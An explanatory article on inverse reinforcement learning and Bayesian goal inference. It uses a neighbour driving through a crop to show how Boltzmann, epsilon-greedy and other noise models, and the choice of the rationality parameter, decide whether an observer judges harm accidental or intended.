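# How models of noise and mistakes let an observer read harm as accident or intent

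## How does an observer work out what another agent wants?

In inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's goals from its behaviour by asking which goals would have led a planner to act that way. The machine learning version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the observer infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the agent wants. Psychologists use such models to explain how people understand one another, and engineers use them to teach machines from human demonstrations. Real agents do not always do what serves their goals, so anyone who builds such a model has to decide how often the agent errs and in what way. When the behaviour did harm, that decision can affect whether the observer judges the harm accidental or intentional.

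### One field, two routes

Agent A grows a crop. Agent B has to reach a gate on the far side of the field, and can go round the crop or drive through it. Both routes take equally long, so they differ only in whether B damages the crop. One morning B drives through it. A has to judge whether B is benign and did this by accident, or is hostile and did it on purpose.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions and a rule for how actions change states. The state is whatever affects what happens next, which in the field means B's position and whether the crop is still standing. At the fork in the track B has two actions, *round* and *through*. A policy is a rule that gives B's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every state. "Always go round" is a policy, and so is "go round on 19 days out of 20". The reward function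 assigns a number to what happens. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an example. The state covers the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. Each shot has a reward of −1, so a rational player tries to take as few as possible.

Suppose the effort of driving to the gate lowers B's reward by 3 on either route. The loss of A's crop lowers a benign B's reward by another 3 but raises a hostile B's by 3. The sum of these amounts for each choice at the fork is its action value, or Q-value, which is the total future reward B can expect after taking that action, provided B chooses well from then on.

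| | Go round | Drive through |
|---|---|---|
| Benign B | −3 | −6 |
| Hostile B | −3 | 0 |

A planner knows its row and picks the column with the higher number. A is in the opposite position, having seen the column and wanting to know the row. (A real neighbour might simply not care about the crop, which would add a third row with −3 in both columns. The example leaves that neighbour out to keep the sums short.)

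### Bayes' rule for goals

The tool for working backwards is Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues apply it to goals in this form, where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, A's opinion of B's goals before the drive. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as B did. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1, is the posterior, A's opinion afterwards. The environment appears in every term because it affects how much A can learn from B's action. If a flood had closed the way round, even a benign B might have had to drive through, and A would learn very little from the tracks in the crop.

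With only two goals in play, odds are easier to handle:

posterior odds of hostile to benign = prior odds × P(through | hostile) / P(through | benign)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the act is under a hostile goal than under a benign one. Suppose A thinks one neighbour in ten is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a hostile B would drive through the crop 95% of the time and a benign B 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 19 and the posterior odds are 19 to 9, so A's probability that B is hostile rises from 10% to about 68%. That is a large change for one morning's evidence, but there is still almost one chance in three that B meant no harm, because most neighbours are benign and they occasionally drive through the crop too.

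### Why a goal alone is not enough

The 95% and the 5% are invented and can't be derived from the table of action values. A reward function ranks B's options but doesn't determine how reliably B takes the best one. To get from goals to probabilities, A needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how B's goals turn into actions, including what mistakes B can make.

The simplest behavioural model assumes that every agent always takes the best action for its goal. A benign B would then drive through with probability zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the prior stops mattering. Even if A initially thought that only one neighbour in a million was hostile, A would become certain that B was. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They use a noise parameter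 called beta, which is higher when agents make fewer mistakes. As beta grows without limit, the posterior probability of any reward function that the observed choice does not maximise goes to zero.

The problem gets worse if B's goal stays the same and B goes round the next day. A hostile B that never errs would not have done that, so both goals now have probability zero. Applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, and A is left with no explanation of B. The inference therefore needs some allowance for error to handle ordinary inconsistent behaviour. Models differ in how much error they allow and what kind.

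### How error entered the models

The mathematics of noisy choice is older than IRL. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, whose central axiom leads to what Decision Science News calls the ratio rule. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance that a person picks it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. People still sometimes pick a weak option, but less often the weaker it is. In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan describes this as a theory of imperfect utility discrimination (people cannot always tell which option is better for them) and credits it with laying the foundations of the economics of discrete choice. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden, working in that field, developed the version in which an option's strength is the exponential of its utility, and applied it to data such as how commuters travel.

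*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) posed the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The difficulty is that many reward functions make any one policy optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because then nothing B does is better or worse than anything else. Ng and Russell used heuristics to favour the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. But their formulation still assumes that behaviour is optimal, so an observer using it could not treat B's drive through the crop as a mistake and would have to conclude that B liked driving through at least as much as going round.

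In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir allow the agent to make mistakes, and they compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. In their model the probability of an action rises exponentially with its action value, so slightly worse actions are fairly common and disastrous ones are rare. Such an agent is usually called Boltzmann-rational, and the rationality parameter, beta, represents the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, in which the agent's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero.

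Their tests used randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect simulated agents. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did. Neither agent's errors followed the exponential rule, so this is some evidence that the rule tolerates other kinds of error. But both agents were close to optimal, so the test provides little evidence about agents that perform badly.

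Their assumption that the agent's policy does not change over time matters a good deal for A. It lets the observer multiply the probabilities of successive actions, which treats each mistake as independent of the others. Three drives through the crop therefore multiply the odds against B three times, even if the same out-of-date map caused all three.

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled noise in the choice of whole paths rather than single actions. They wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records, and they assumed that the data were noisy and the driving imperfect. Many probability distributions over routes match the average features of the recorded trips. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences beyond what the data require.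 Under this distribution, routes with equal reward are equally probable, and a route's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

The probability of each path depends on whether a model applies noise to each action or to whole paths. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch. With noise at each action, the path that branches off alone has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. With noise over whole paths, each has a probability of one third. If the lone path runs through A's crop, an observer who thinks B is indifferent to the crop would expect to find tracks in it half the time under the first model and a third of the time under the second, with the same goals and the same map. On the taxi data, the whole-path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers covered, against 77.3% for the action-by-action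 model, a small but statistically significant gain.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Bayesian IRL had by then worked only in fairly simple environments, while methods from the maximum-entropy family had scaled to much larger ones.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum applied the same mathematics to psychology, as a theory of how people interpret others' actions. In their theory, an observer expects agents to plan approximately rationally, with Boltzmann noise representing their departures from rational planning, and infers their goals from their actions. Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. In their simplest model, an agent pursues one fixed goal, so the only possible explanation is that she pursues hers very noisily. A second model lets goals change along the way, so she may have changed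 her mind. A third allows subgoals, so she may have had a letter to post first.

The noise term in such a model covers whatever behavior the observer's list of goals cannot explain. If A's list had no hostile goal on it, A would blame the flattened crop on terrible driving, however often it happened. An observer whose list includes hostile goals but whose model makes no allowance for error would make the opposite mistake and treat anyone who misses a turn as hostile.

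Researchers soon moved from mazes to harm. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies inverse planning to goals that concern another agent, such as helping or hindering someone trying to climb a hill or open a box. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) presents models that distinguish friend from foe after a single observation, which is the position A is in.

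### Four explanations of the same tracks

Boltzmann noise covers one sort of mistake. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that a Boltzmann agent works out the value of every state in advance and errs only when it picks an action. Such a model has trouble explaining why people lock themselves out of the house or lose a game of chess, because each action may have been the one they meant to take. People also act on false beliefs or in ignorance. Separating these cases for B gives four explanations of the damage.

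B may have wanted the harm. Flattening the crop was the aim, or part of it, and driving through was the best action available.

B may have slipped. It meant to take the turning but accidentally steered the wrong way, so the action it executed differed from the one it intended.

B may have planned badly, choosing a track that looked promising without thinking far enough ahead to see that it ends in the crop with no room to turn. In that case, B made no slip in carrying out its plan.

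Or B may have believed something false, for instance that A had already brought in the harvest. Given that belief, both the plan and the driving were fine. This case also includes ignorance, where B didn't know that anything was growing there.

The last three are accidents, in the sense that B did not intend the harm. Alanqary and colleagues add a rarer mistake, in which the agent is temporarily confused about the goal itself, as when someone who means to spell "pear" stacks the letters "paer".

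The pattern of an agent's behaviour can help an observer tell the explanations apart. Alanqary and colleagues compare a person who takes one step out of the door before going back for their keys with a person who walks all the way to the bus stop first. The single step could be a slip, while the longer walk looks like a failure to plan. Tracks in the field that swerve into the crop and straight out again suggest a slip. Tracks that run steadily from one side to the other mostly rule out a slip, but they fit a bad plan, a false belief and a hostile goal about equally well.

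A has practical reasons to care whether B meant the harm. People tend to forgive harm they think was unintended. The remedies also differ, because telling B about the crop would correct a false belief but do nothing about malice.

Each explanation also adds to the probability that a benign B drives through, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways this could happen. Suppose the 5% used earlier consists of 2% for slips, 2% for bad plans and 1% for false beliefs. An observer whose model of behaviour includes only slips will use 2% instead of 5%. With the same tracks and the same prior, the likelihood ratio then rises from 19 to 47.5, and the probability that B is hostile rises from 68% to 84%.

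## How strongly does one harmful act point to a hostile goal?

Tracks through the crop are strong evidence of hostility only if a benign B would rarely have made them. How often a benign B would make them depends on the noise model, so for the same damage and the same prior, A's probability that B is hostile can be as low as 5% or higher than 99%.

Suppose a benign B values driving through at 2 less than going round, while a hostile B values it at 2 more. Suppose A is fairly trusting and thinks one neighbour in 20 is hostile, a prior of 5%.

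### Boltzmann noise

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

where Q is the action value under that goal and β is beta, the rationality parameter. When beta is zero, every action is equally probable, however bad it is. Only differences between action values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The effort of driving, which is the same on both routes, therefore drops out.

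With two routes, a benign B drives through with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2β)), and a hostile B does so with probability exp(2β) / (1 + exp(2β)). The likelihood ratio of hostile to benign is therefore exp(2β).

| Beta | Chance that a benign B drives through | Likelihood ratio | Probability that B is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.7 | 13% |
| 1 | 12% | 7.4 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 55 | 74% |
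| 4 | 0.03% | 2,981 | 99% |

The observer can interpret the size of beta only after fixing the units of reward. Beta multiplies the action values, so doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling beta.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential rule for an agent that accepts an average reward within some margin of the best possible. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the probability distributions that meet this condition, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the margin itself. A wider margin means a lower beta. This is a good reason to use the rule if A knows only how much reward B loses to mistakes on average, but it isn't evidence that B's mistakes follow the rule.

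### Epsilon-greedy noise

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best action except for a fixed chance, epsilon (ε), of picking at random from all n available actions. The random pick can land on the best action too, so

P(best action | goal) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other action | goal) = ε/n

The rule is familiar from reinforcement learning, where programs use random actions to explore. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude it from their model, in which the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can.

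With two routes, a benign B drives through with probability ε/2 and a hostile B with probability 1 − ε/2.

| Epsilon | Chance that a benign B drives through | Likelihood ratio | Probability that B is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 5.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 84% |

An epsilon of 0.1 gives the 95% and 5% from the earlier example. Their ratio is 19, which turns prior odds of 1 to 19 into even odds.

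Definitions of epsilon vary. In the model that Alanqary and colleagues use, a slip always produces an action other than the intended one. With two routes and an epsilon of 0.1, a benign B would therefore drive through 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability A assigns to B being hostile would be 32% instead of 50%.

At this one fork, A could not tell Boltzmann noise from epsilon-greedy noise. Under Boltzmann noise with a beta of about 1.47, a benign B also drives through 5% of the time, and A's probability that B has a hostile goal is again 50%. The two models make different predictions when the stakes or the number of options change.

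### What happens as the noise shrinks

In both tables, A becomes more suspicious as errors become rarer. As beta grows without limit or epsilon falls to zero, A's judgment approaches that of an observer who allows for no error. That observer concludes that B has a hostile goal unless the prior probability of one is exactly zero.

Suppose A initially thinks that one neighbour in a million is hostile. Under Boltzmann noise with a beta of 6.9, a single drive through the crop is enough to raise A's belief that the driver is hostile to 50%. Epsilon would have to fall to two in a million to have the same effect. Raising beta from 1 to 7 therefore removes almost all protection against false accusations, even though it may seem like a modest adjustment.

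Jeon and colleagues describe the limit as a hard constraint on the reward function. As in Ng and Russell's method, the chosen option must be worth at least as much to the agent as every alternative, so a neighbour who drives through the crop may be indifferent to it. Suppose A's prior is 5% that B is hostile, 5% that B is indifferent and 90% that B is benign. Without noise, a hostile B always drives through, an indifferent B does so half the time and a benign B never does. After seeing B drive through, A would conclude that B is hostile with probability two thirds and indifferent with probability one third.

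Ghosal and colleagues also bound how fast the true goal loses support after a mistake. The probability of the mistaken choice under that goal is at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse the choice was than the best one available. For a benign B at the fork, the loss is 2, so with a β of 4 the bound is 0.03%.

### Whose loss counts

The loss in that bound is measured by B's own goal, so the crop's value to A matters only as far as B cares about it. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, describe an agent with this kind of noise as more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when its options have similar value. These stakes are the agent's, and they can differ greatly from the victim's.

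An odd consequence is that the better A thinks of benign neighbours, the harder it is for A to believe that one of them flattened the crop by mistake. Suppose beta is 1 and a hostile B still gains 2 from the damage. If A assumes that benign neighbours are only mildly well disposed and lose 0.5 from it, the tracks raise A's probability of hostility to 11%. If A assumes that they are devoted friends who lose 6, the same tracks raise it to 95%.

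Under epsilon-greedy noise, by contrast, a benign B's mistake has the same probability whether B loses almost nothing or a great deal by it, because only the ranking of the options matters. The next table compares the two models in three versions of the field, all with the same loss to A. The middle columns give the value to B of driving through compared with going round, and the last two give the probability that B is hostile.

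| Driving through the crop | Benign B | Hostile B | Boltzmann, beta 1 | Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes as much effort as going round | −2 | +2 | 28% | 50% |
| saves B effort worth 1.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 | 12% | 50% |
| damages B's tyres at a cost of 3 | −5 | −1 | 68% | 5% |

The Boltzmann model handles the shortcut case better. A benign B in a hurry has a reason to cut through that has nothing to do with A, so it makes sense for A to be less suspicious. An epsilon-greedy observer ignores that reason, because going round is still slightly better for a benign B.

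The case is harder when driving through the crop damages B's tyres. Under Boltzmann noise, a hostile B would still drive through 27% of the time and a benign B only 0.7% of the time, so the act is about 40 times as likely from a hostile B. Under epsilon-greedy noise, even a hostile B now prefers to go round. Either kind of neighbour would end up in the crop only by a random slip, which is equally likely for both, so A learns nothing about B's goal. I expect most people would agree with the epsilon-greedy observer at least that the damage weakens the evidence of hostility. When a driver wrecks their own car on someone's fence, the wreck usually makes an accident look more likely.

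People take more care when more is at stake, which supports modelling their mistakes as Boltzmann noise. But sneezing at the wheel doesn't become exponentially rarer when the crop that could be damaged is more valuable. An observer who treats all errors as Boltzmann noise will therefore underestimate how likely serious accidents are, while one who treats them all as epsilon-greedy noise will miss the difference between carelessness about something trivial and carelessness about something important.

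### How many things could B have done?

At a real fork, B could also stop, reverse, turn into the ditch and so on. Suppose there are ten actions instead of two, and epsilon is still 0.1. A benign B now drives through the crop with probability 1%, since each action gets a tenth of the random picks. A hostile B does so with probability 91%. The likelihood ratio is 91, and A's probability of hostility rises from 50% to 83%. It rises even though B is no more careful than before, because A spreads the same amount of error over more actions.

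Real slips tend to be close to the intended action. Alanqary and colleagues give examples such as walking a step too far or picking up the block next to the intended one, although their model draws slips uniformly from the other actions. A driver who misses a turning goes straight on. If the crop lies straight ahead, perhaps half of all slips end in it, which returns a benign B's chance of damaging it to 5% and A's confidence that B is hostile to about 50%. If B would have to turn back and open a gate to reach the crop, perhaps one slip in 1,000 ends there, and A should be more than 99% sure of hostility. To judge whether the damage was intended, A therefore needs to know which errors are easy to make at that fork, as well as how often B errs.

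The probabilities under Boltzmann noise also change when options are added, even if the new options are nearly copies of old ones. Suppose beta is 1, and A notices that the way round consists of nine equally good parallel lanes. Each lane adds its own term to the sum in the Boltzmann formula.

| Routes on A's list | Probability that B is hostile |
|---|---|
| one round, one through | 28% |
| nine round, one through | 62% |
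| one round, nine through | 9% |

A benign B is less likely to end up in the crop if nine lanes go round it, but will end up there more than half the time if nine tracks go through it. If the lanes differ only by a few feet, these numbers should not affect A's opinion of B.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's choices depend on near-duplicates in this way. They asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left path but three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share choosing the left path would fall to 23%, but 41% chose it.

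Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / total similarity of the path to all available paths

If the three right-hand paths count as near-copies, together they get the weight of one path, so LESS predicted that the left path's share would stay at 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. Only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the result doesn't show that LESS is exactly right. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted. In A's field, an observer who treats the parallel lanes as one option would get 28% in every row of the table.

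Near-duplicates also distort what an observer infers. Bobu and colleagues found that a Boltzmann observer learns too little from a path that resembles many others, because so many good alternatives lower its probability, and too much from a path that resembles few. A would therefore be too quick to suspect B if B took a lone track through a field with many lanes around it.

LESS was better in only some tests. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of behaviour, the observer was more accurate with whichever model matched the way the simulated people chose. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. The arm could move in too many ways to list, so the observer had to sample alternatives, and its conclusions depended on the sample. When participants kept the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from single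 demonstrations with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size.

A never sees the list of options B had in mind. Jeon and colleagues point out that an observer who guesses that list wrongly may infer the wrong reward function. Human observers probably don't consider every option. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 people to guess what an agent was collecting parts to build. A Boltzmann observer model that considered every available plan matched people's guesses less well when the agent had more parts left to collect, and so more possible plans. A model that favoured easily predicted plans did not show this decline.

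### Repeated acts

If B's errors are independent from one day to the next, A multiplies the likelihood ratios. At the original fork, with its symmetrical stakes, a drive through the crop multiplies the odds of hostility by exp(2β) and a trip round divides them by the same amount. After h harmful trips and k harmless ones,

posterior odds = prior odds × exp(2β × (h − k))

With a beta of 1, two harmful trips raise the probability of A from 5% to 74%, and three raise it to over 95%. One harmful trip followed by one harmless trip returns it to 5%.

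A's estimate depends only on the difference between the number of days B flattens the crop and the number of days B doesn't. If B flattens it on five days out of ten, A again puts the probability of hostility at 5%, the same as for a neighbour A has never seen drive. This is because the two goals fit the record equally badly. At this beta, a benign B would drive through on about 12% of days and a hostile B on about 88%. An indifferent B would do it on half the days. If A's prior includes a 5% chance of an indifferent neighbour and a 5% chance of a hostile one, the mixed record raises the probability of indifference to 80%.

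A harmless act can be more or less informative than a harmful one. In the version of the field where the track through the crop saves B effort worth 1.5, driving through multiplies the odds that B is hostile by only 2.6, because benign neighbours often take the shortcut too. Going round divides those odds by 21, because a hostile B would have had two reasons to drive through: to do damage and to save effort. One day of going round therefore outweighs three days of driving through. If driving through would damage B's tyres, going round is weak evidence of goodwill, because a hostile B would usually go round too.

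These sums also assume that B does not adapt its behaviour to what has already happened. A hostile B might go round every day for a month to win A's trust and then flatten the crop just before harvest. That month would count heavily in B's favour, even though B planned it as part of the attack.

### Noise on whole paths

Levine and colleagues explain that the path-level noise of Ziebart and colleagues can also be written as a series of single choices. The action values then have to include soft values. The ordinary value of a place is the reward from the best way onward. Its soft value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all the ways onward, so a place is worth more if several good routes lead on from it. In the earlier example of three equally good paths, the stretch that two of them share has a soft value log 2 higher than the lone path's. A traveller at the fork is therefore twice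 as likely to take the shared stretch, which makes the three paths equally likely.

Ziebart and colleagues object to noise on ordinary action values because paths then compete only with the alternatives at each fork, not with paths that branched off earlier. As a result, the best route may not be the most probable, and the probabilities can change if the traveller makes the same journey in reverse. Noise on whole paths avoids these problems, but it makes the number of similar routes matter. Neither model is ideal for A, because A's suspicion of B would depend on where the lanes happen to fork under the first and on how many lanes there are under the second.

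Chance events cause a more serious problem because, as Ghosal and colleagues note, a person cannot choose a whole path in advance if luck affects where they end up. Ziebart and colleagues assume that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and they approximate the probability of a path as proportional to exp(reward) times the probability of the chance events along it.

Suppose that assumption fails. The only open lane runs past the crop and is icy, and any driver has a 10% chance of skidding into the crop. A skid is worth −2 to a benign B and 2 to a hostile B. If B skids, the likelihood ratio should be 1, because the chance of skidding doesn't depend on B's goal, and A's probability that B is hostile should stay at 5%. The approximate formula instead gives the skid a probability of 45% for a hostile B and 1.5% for a benign one, a ratio of about 30, which raises A's probability of hostility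 to 62%. In effect, the formula treats the skid as partly B's choice. The step-by-step version in Levine and colleagues averages over chance events when it computes the value of each action, so only B's choices count as evidence, and here B had no choice.

### Errors confined to a few acts

A model with a single beta for all of B's actions fits poorly when B is a careful driver who has one bad day. A beta high enough to explain months of good driving makes the one lapse almost impossible for a benign B, while a beta low enough to explain the lapse implies many more lapses than B has had.

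Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give each action its own reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the action values as beta does. Their prior has a sharp peak at full reliability and a long tail, which makes most actions likely to be near-optimal but allows a few to be far from optimal. The method alternates between estimating the reward function and estimating each action's reliability, and actions with low reliability have little influence on the reward estimate.

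In a simplified version with two levels, B drives with a beta of 4 on 95% of days and chooses completely at random on the other 5%. A benign B then drives through the crop with probability 2.5%, almost entirely because of the random days. The likelihood ratio is about 38, and A's probability that B is hostile is 67%, compared with 99% when beta is 4 every day. However much a benign B cares about the crop, the chance of an accident never falls below 2.5%. The model keeps the sensitivity of Boltzmann noise to small losses and adds a minimum rate of serious accidents, as under epsilon-greedy noise.

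Zheng and colleagues tested their method in simulated grid worlds where 10% of the paths were very unreliable. To make those paths easier to identify, they used one reliability value for each path instead of each action. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than both Ramachandran and Amir's method and a version of their own whose prior had no long tail. They then tested their method on data from more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were by empty taxis or were trips that people had labelled as apparent detours. Their method was again the best, this time at predicting the routes of taxis with passengers.

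But the taxi data contain few accidents in the sense that matters to A. Empty taxis have a different goal, which is to find passengers, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that some drivers with passengers take detours deliberately to charge more. The researchers count both kinds of trip as noise because neither helps to estimate how taxis normally choose a route, and they propose using the method to catch fraudulent drivers. If B goes round the crop on 19 days and drives through it once, such a method could mark that day as unusual for B, but A still wouldn't know whether B missed the turning or lost its temper.

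## How should the noise level be set, and what does a wrong setting do?

Researchers rarely measure beta. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work often leaves it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picks a single value by rule of thumb and uses it for every kind of behaviour. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the noise level as known, citing common convention, and leaves estimating it to future work.

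The effect of beta depends on the units of reward, so a default of 1 isn't neutral. With a prior of 5%, this default makes hostility 28% likely after one drive through the crop. If A had measured reward in units half as large, the same beta would make hostility 74% likely.

### Measuring noise when the goal is known

To find out how often someone errs, an observer needs to know what they were trying to do. Ghosal and colleagues therefore start with a calibration phase. They give people a known reward function, such as a number of points for each colour of tile, and record what they choose. The estimate of beta is the value that makes those choices most probable:

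estimated β = the β that maximises the product of P(choice | known reward, β) over all calibration choices

The observer then keeps this value while inferring an unknown reward function from new choices.

If B had a crop of its own, A could also set beta from how often B flattens it. Suppose B would lose 2 by flattening its crop and does so on one day in 20. A would then set beta to about 1.47, the value that gives this accident rate. This assumes that B pays as much attention next to A's field as next to its own.

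Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on a simulated 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. The observer had to infer how much reward each of four colours gave. The simulated people demonstrated a route, picked the better of two routes, or stopped a robot partway along its path. They gave five responses to each of four known reward functions for calibration, then five to the unknown one. The researchers compared an observer that assumed a beta of 1 with one that used the fitted value and one that knew the true value. They scored each by its regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

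Overestimating beta, which means assuming too little noise, raised regret much more than underestimating it. When the simulated people were much noisier than the default beta implied, the fitted observer had far lower regret than the default one and nearly matched the observer that knew the true beta. When people were less noisy than the default implied, the default observer did about as well as the others.

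### Why overestimating care is costly

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. One is that if a person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever beta the observer assumes. An observer who expects noise from a flawless agent should therefore still favour the right answer. But the proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann fraction, and the denominator also depends on the reward function. With a beta of 1, a benign B that loses 2 by driving through goes round 88% of the time, while a devoted friend that loses 6 goes round 99.8% of the time. One trip round therefore fits the devoted friend better, even if B is only mildly benign. The proposition does hold for A's two goals with equal and opposite stakes, because going round favours the benign goal whenever beta is above zero.

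Another proposition is that an observer becomes more confident as the assumed beta rises. With beta at zero, the observer would learn nothing from a choice. As beta approaches infinity, the observer would rule out every reward function that the choice does not maximise, including the true one if the choice was a mistake.

The most important proposition for A is that the probability of a mistake is at most exp(−β × loss). After a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function therefore falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. The limit comes from keeping only the best option's term in the denominator of the Boltzmann fraction, which makes the fraction larger. For a benign B at the fork, each increase of 1 in beta divides the limit by about 7.4. The losses from repeated accidents add up in the exponent, so the limit for three accidents is 0.25% if beta is 1 and about four in 100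 billion if beta is 4.

Suppose B is benign and has a true beta of 1. After one accident, an observer who assumes a beta of 0.5 is a little too lenient, putting the probability that B is malicious at 13% instead of 28%. An observer who assumes a beta of 4 puts it at 99% and is almost certain, wrongly, that B is malicious.

Underestimating beta seems to do little harm partly because Ghosal and colleagues measured the harm as regret. Regret depends only on the behavior the inferred reward function leads to, so an observer can misjudge the strength of a preference without adding regret if the best route stays the same. When they compared the inferred reward values with the true ones directly, the default observer did worse than the fitted one even where it had underestimated beta.

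Jeon and colleagues also tested misspecification, but of a different noise parameter. Their simulated person could respond to a robot heading for lava by correcting its path or switching it off. The parameter, beta-zero, describes how rationally the person chooses between these two types of response. A robot that assumes a high beta-zero infers more from the choice. If the person switches it off when a correction was possible, the robot infers that every available correction was probably bad.

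The researchers varied both the person's true beta-zero and the value the robot assumed, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. The robot's beliefs were furthest from the correct ones, and regret was high, when the person picked the type of response at random (a true value of zero) but the robot assumed otherwise. When the true value was 2.5 or more, a wrong setting changed the robot's beliefs very little. For A, the comparable case to a true value of zero is a B who never noticed the fork and so did not choose a route.

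Jeon and colleagues also found that the correct beta-zero did not always give the lowest regret. They averaged regret over all the reward functions the robot still thought possible, so a robot that was overconfident but usually right could probably score better than one with accurate beliefs. An observer who tunes the noise level for good results may therefore misjudge how often people err.

### Biased agents and real people

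People often make systematic errors, which a single noise level can't represent. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too little about the future, people who gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. In each case, they compared the default and fitted observers with one that knew the exact bias.

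Fitting beta helped with the first two biases. When simulated people had both at once, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 for the observer whose model included the biases. The fitted observer's model did not include the biases, but it gave the people's choices less weight. When the people were short-sighted, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 achieved much of the same benefit, and raising it to 5 made the results worse.

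Fitting the noise parameter, beta, did not help with optimism bias. The best-fitting beta varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next. At some levels of bias, all the candidate reward functions also explained the behaviour about equally badly, and changing beta could not reveal which was right.

Their study of real people had only seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. To make demonstrations difficult, the researchers had the grid advance six steps a second, and anyone who failed to press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. For each reward function, they fitted beta on the other four and then tested how well the observer could infer the one left out.

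The fitted value worked significantly better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02). For comparisons, where people made few mistakes, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), since an observer who knows that someone's demonstrations are unreliable can ask for comparisons instead. The study had only seven participants and used an interface built to cause slips, so it shows that calibration can help but is weak evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

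### When the other agent may be a threat

Everyone in these experiments was trying to teach the observer something, and nobody stood to gain if the observer attributed bad behaviour to noise. A hostile B does gain from this, because an observer who assumes too much noise will keep excusing B even if it drives through the crop every day.

The odds formula for repeated trips shows how long this lasts. With a prior of 5%, A considers B more likely hostile than benign once harmful trips outnumber harmless ones by more than about 1.5/β. Halving β doubles the wait, and if β is zero, A never reaches that conclusion. The next table compares the wait with the risk of a false accusation. Its last column assumes that B is benign, has a true β of 1 and keeps passing the field indefinitely.

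| Beta that A assumes | Excess of harmful trips before A thinks B is probably hostile | Chance that a benign B ever reaches that excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 1 | 14% |

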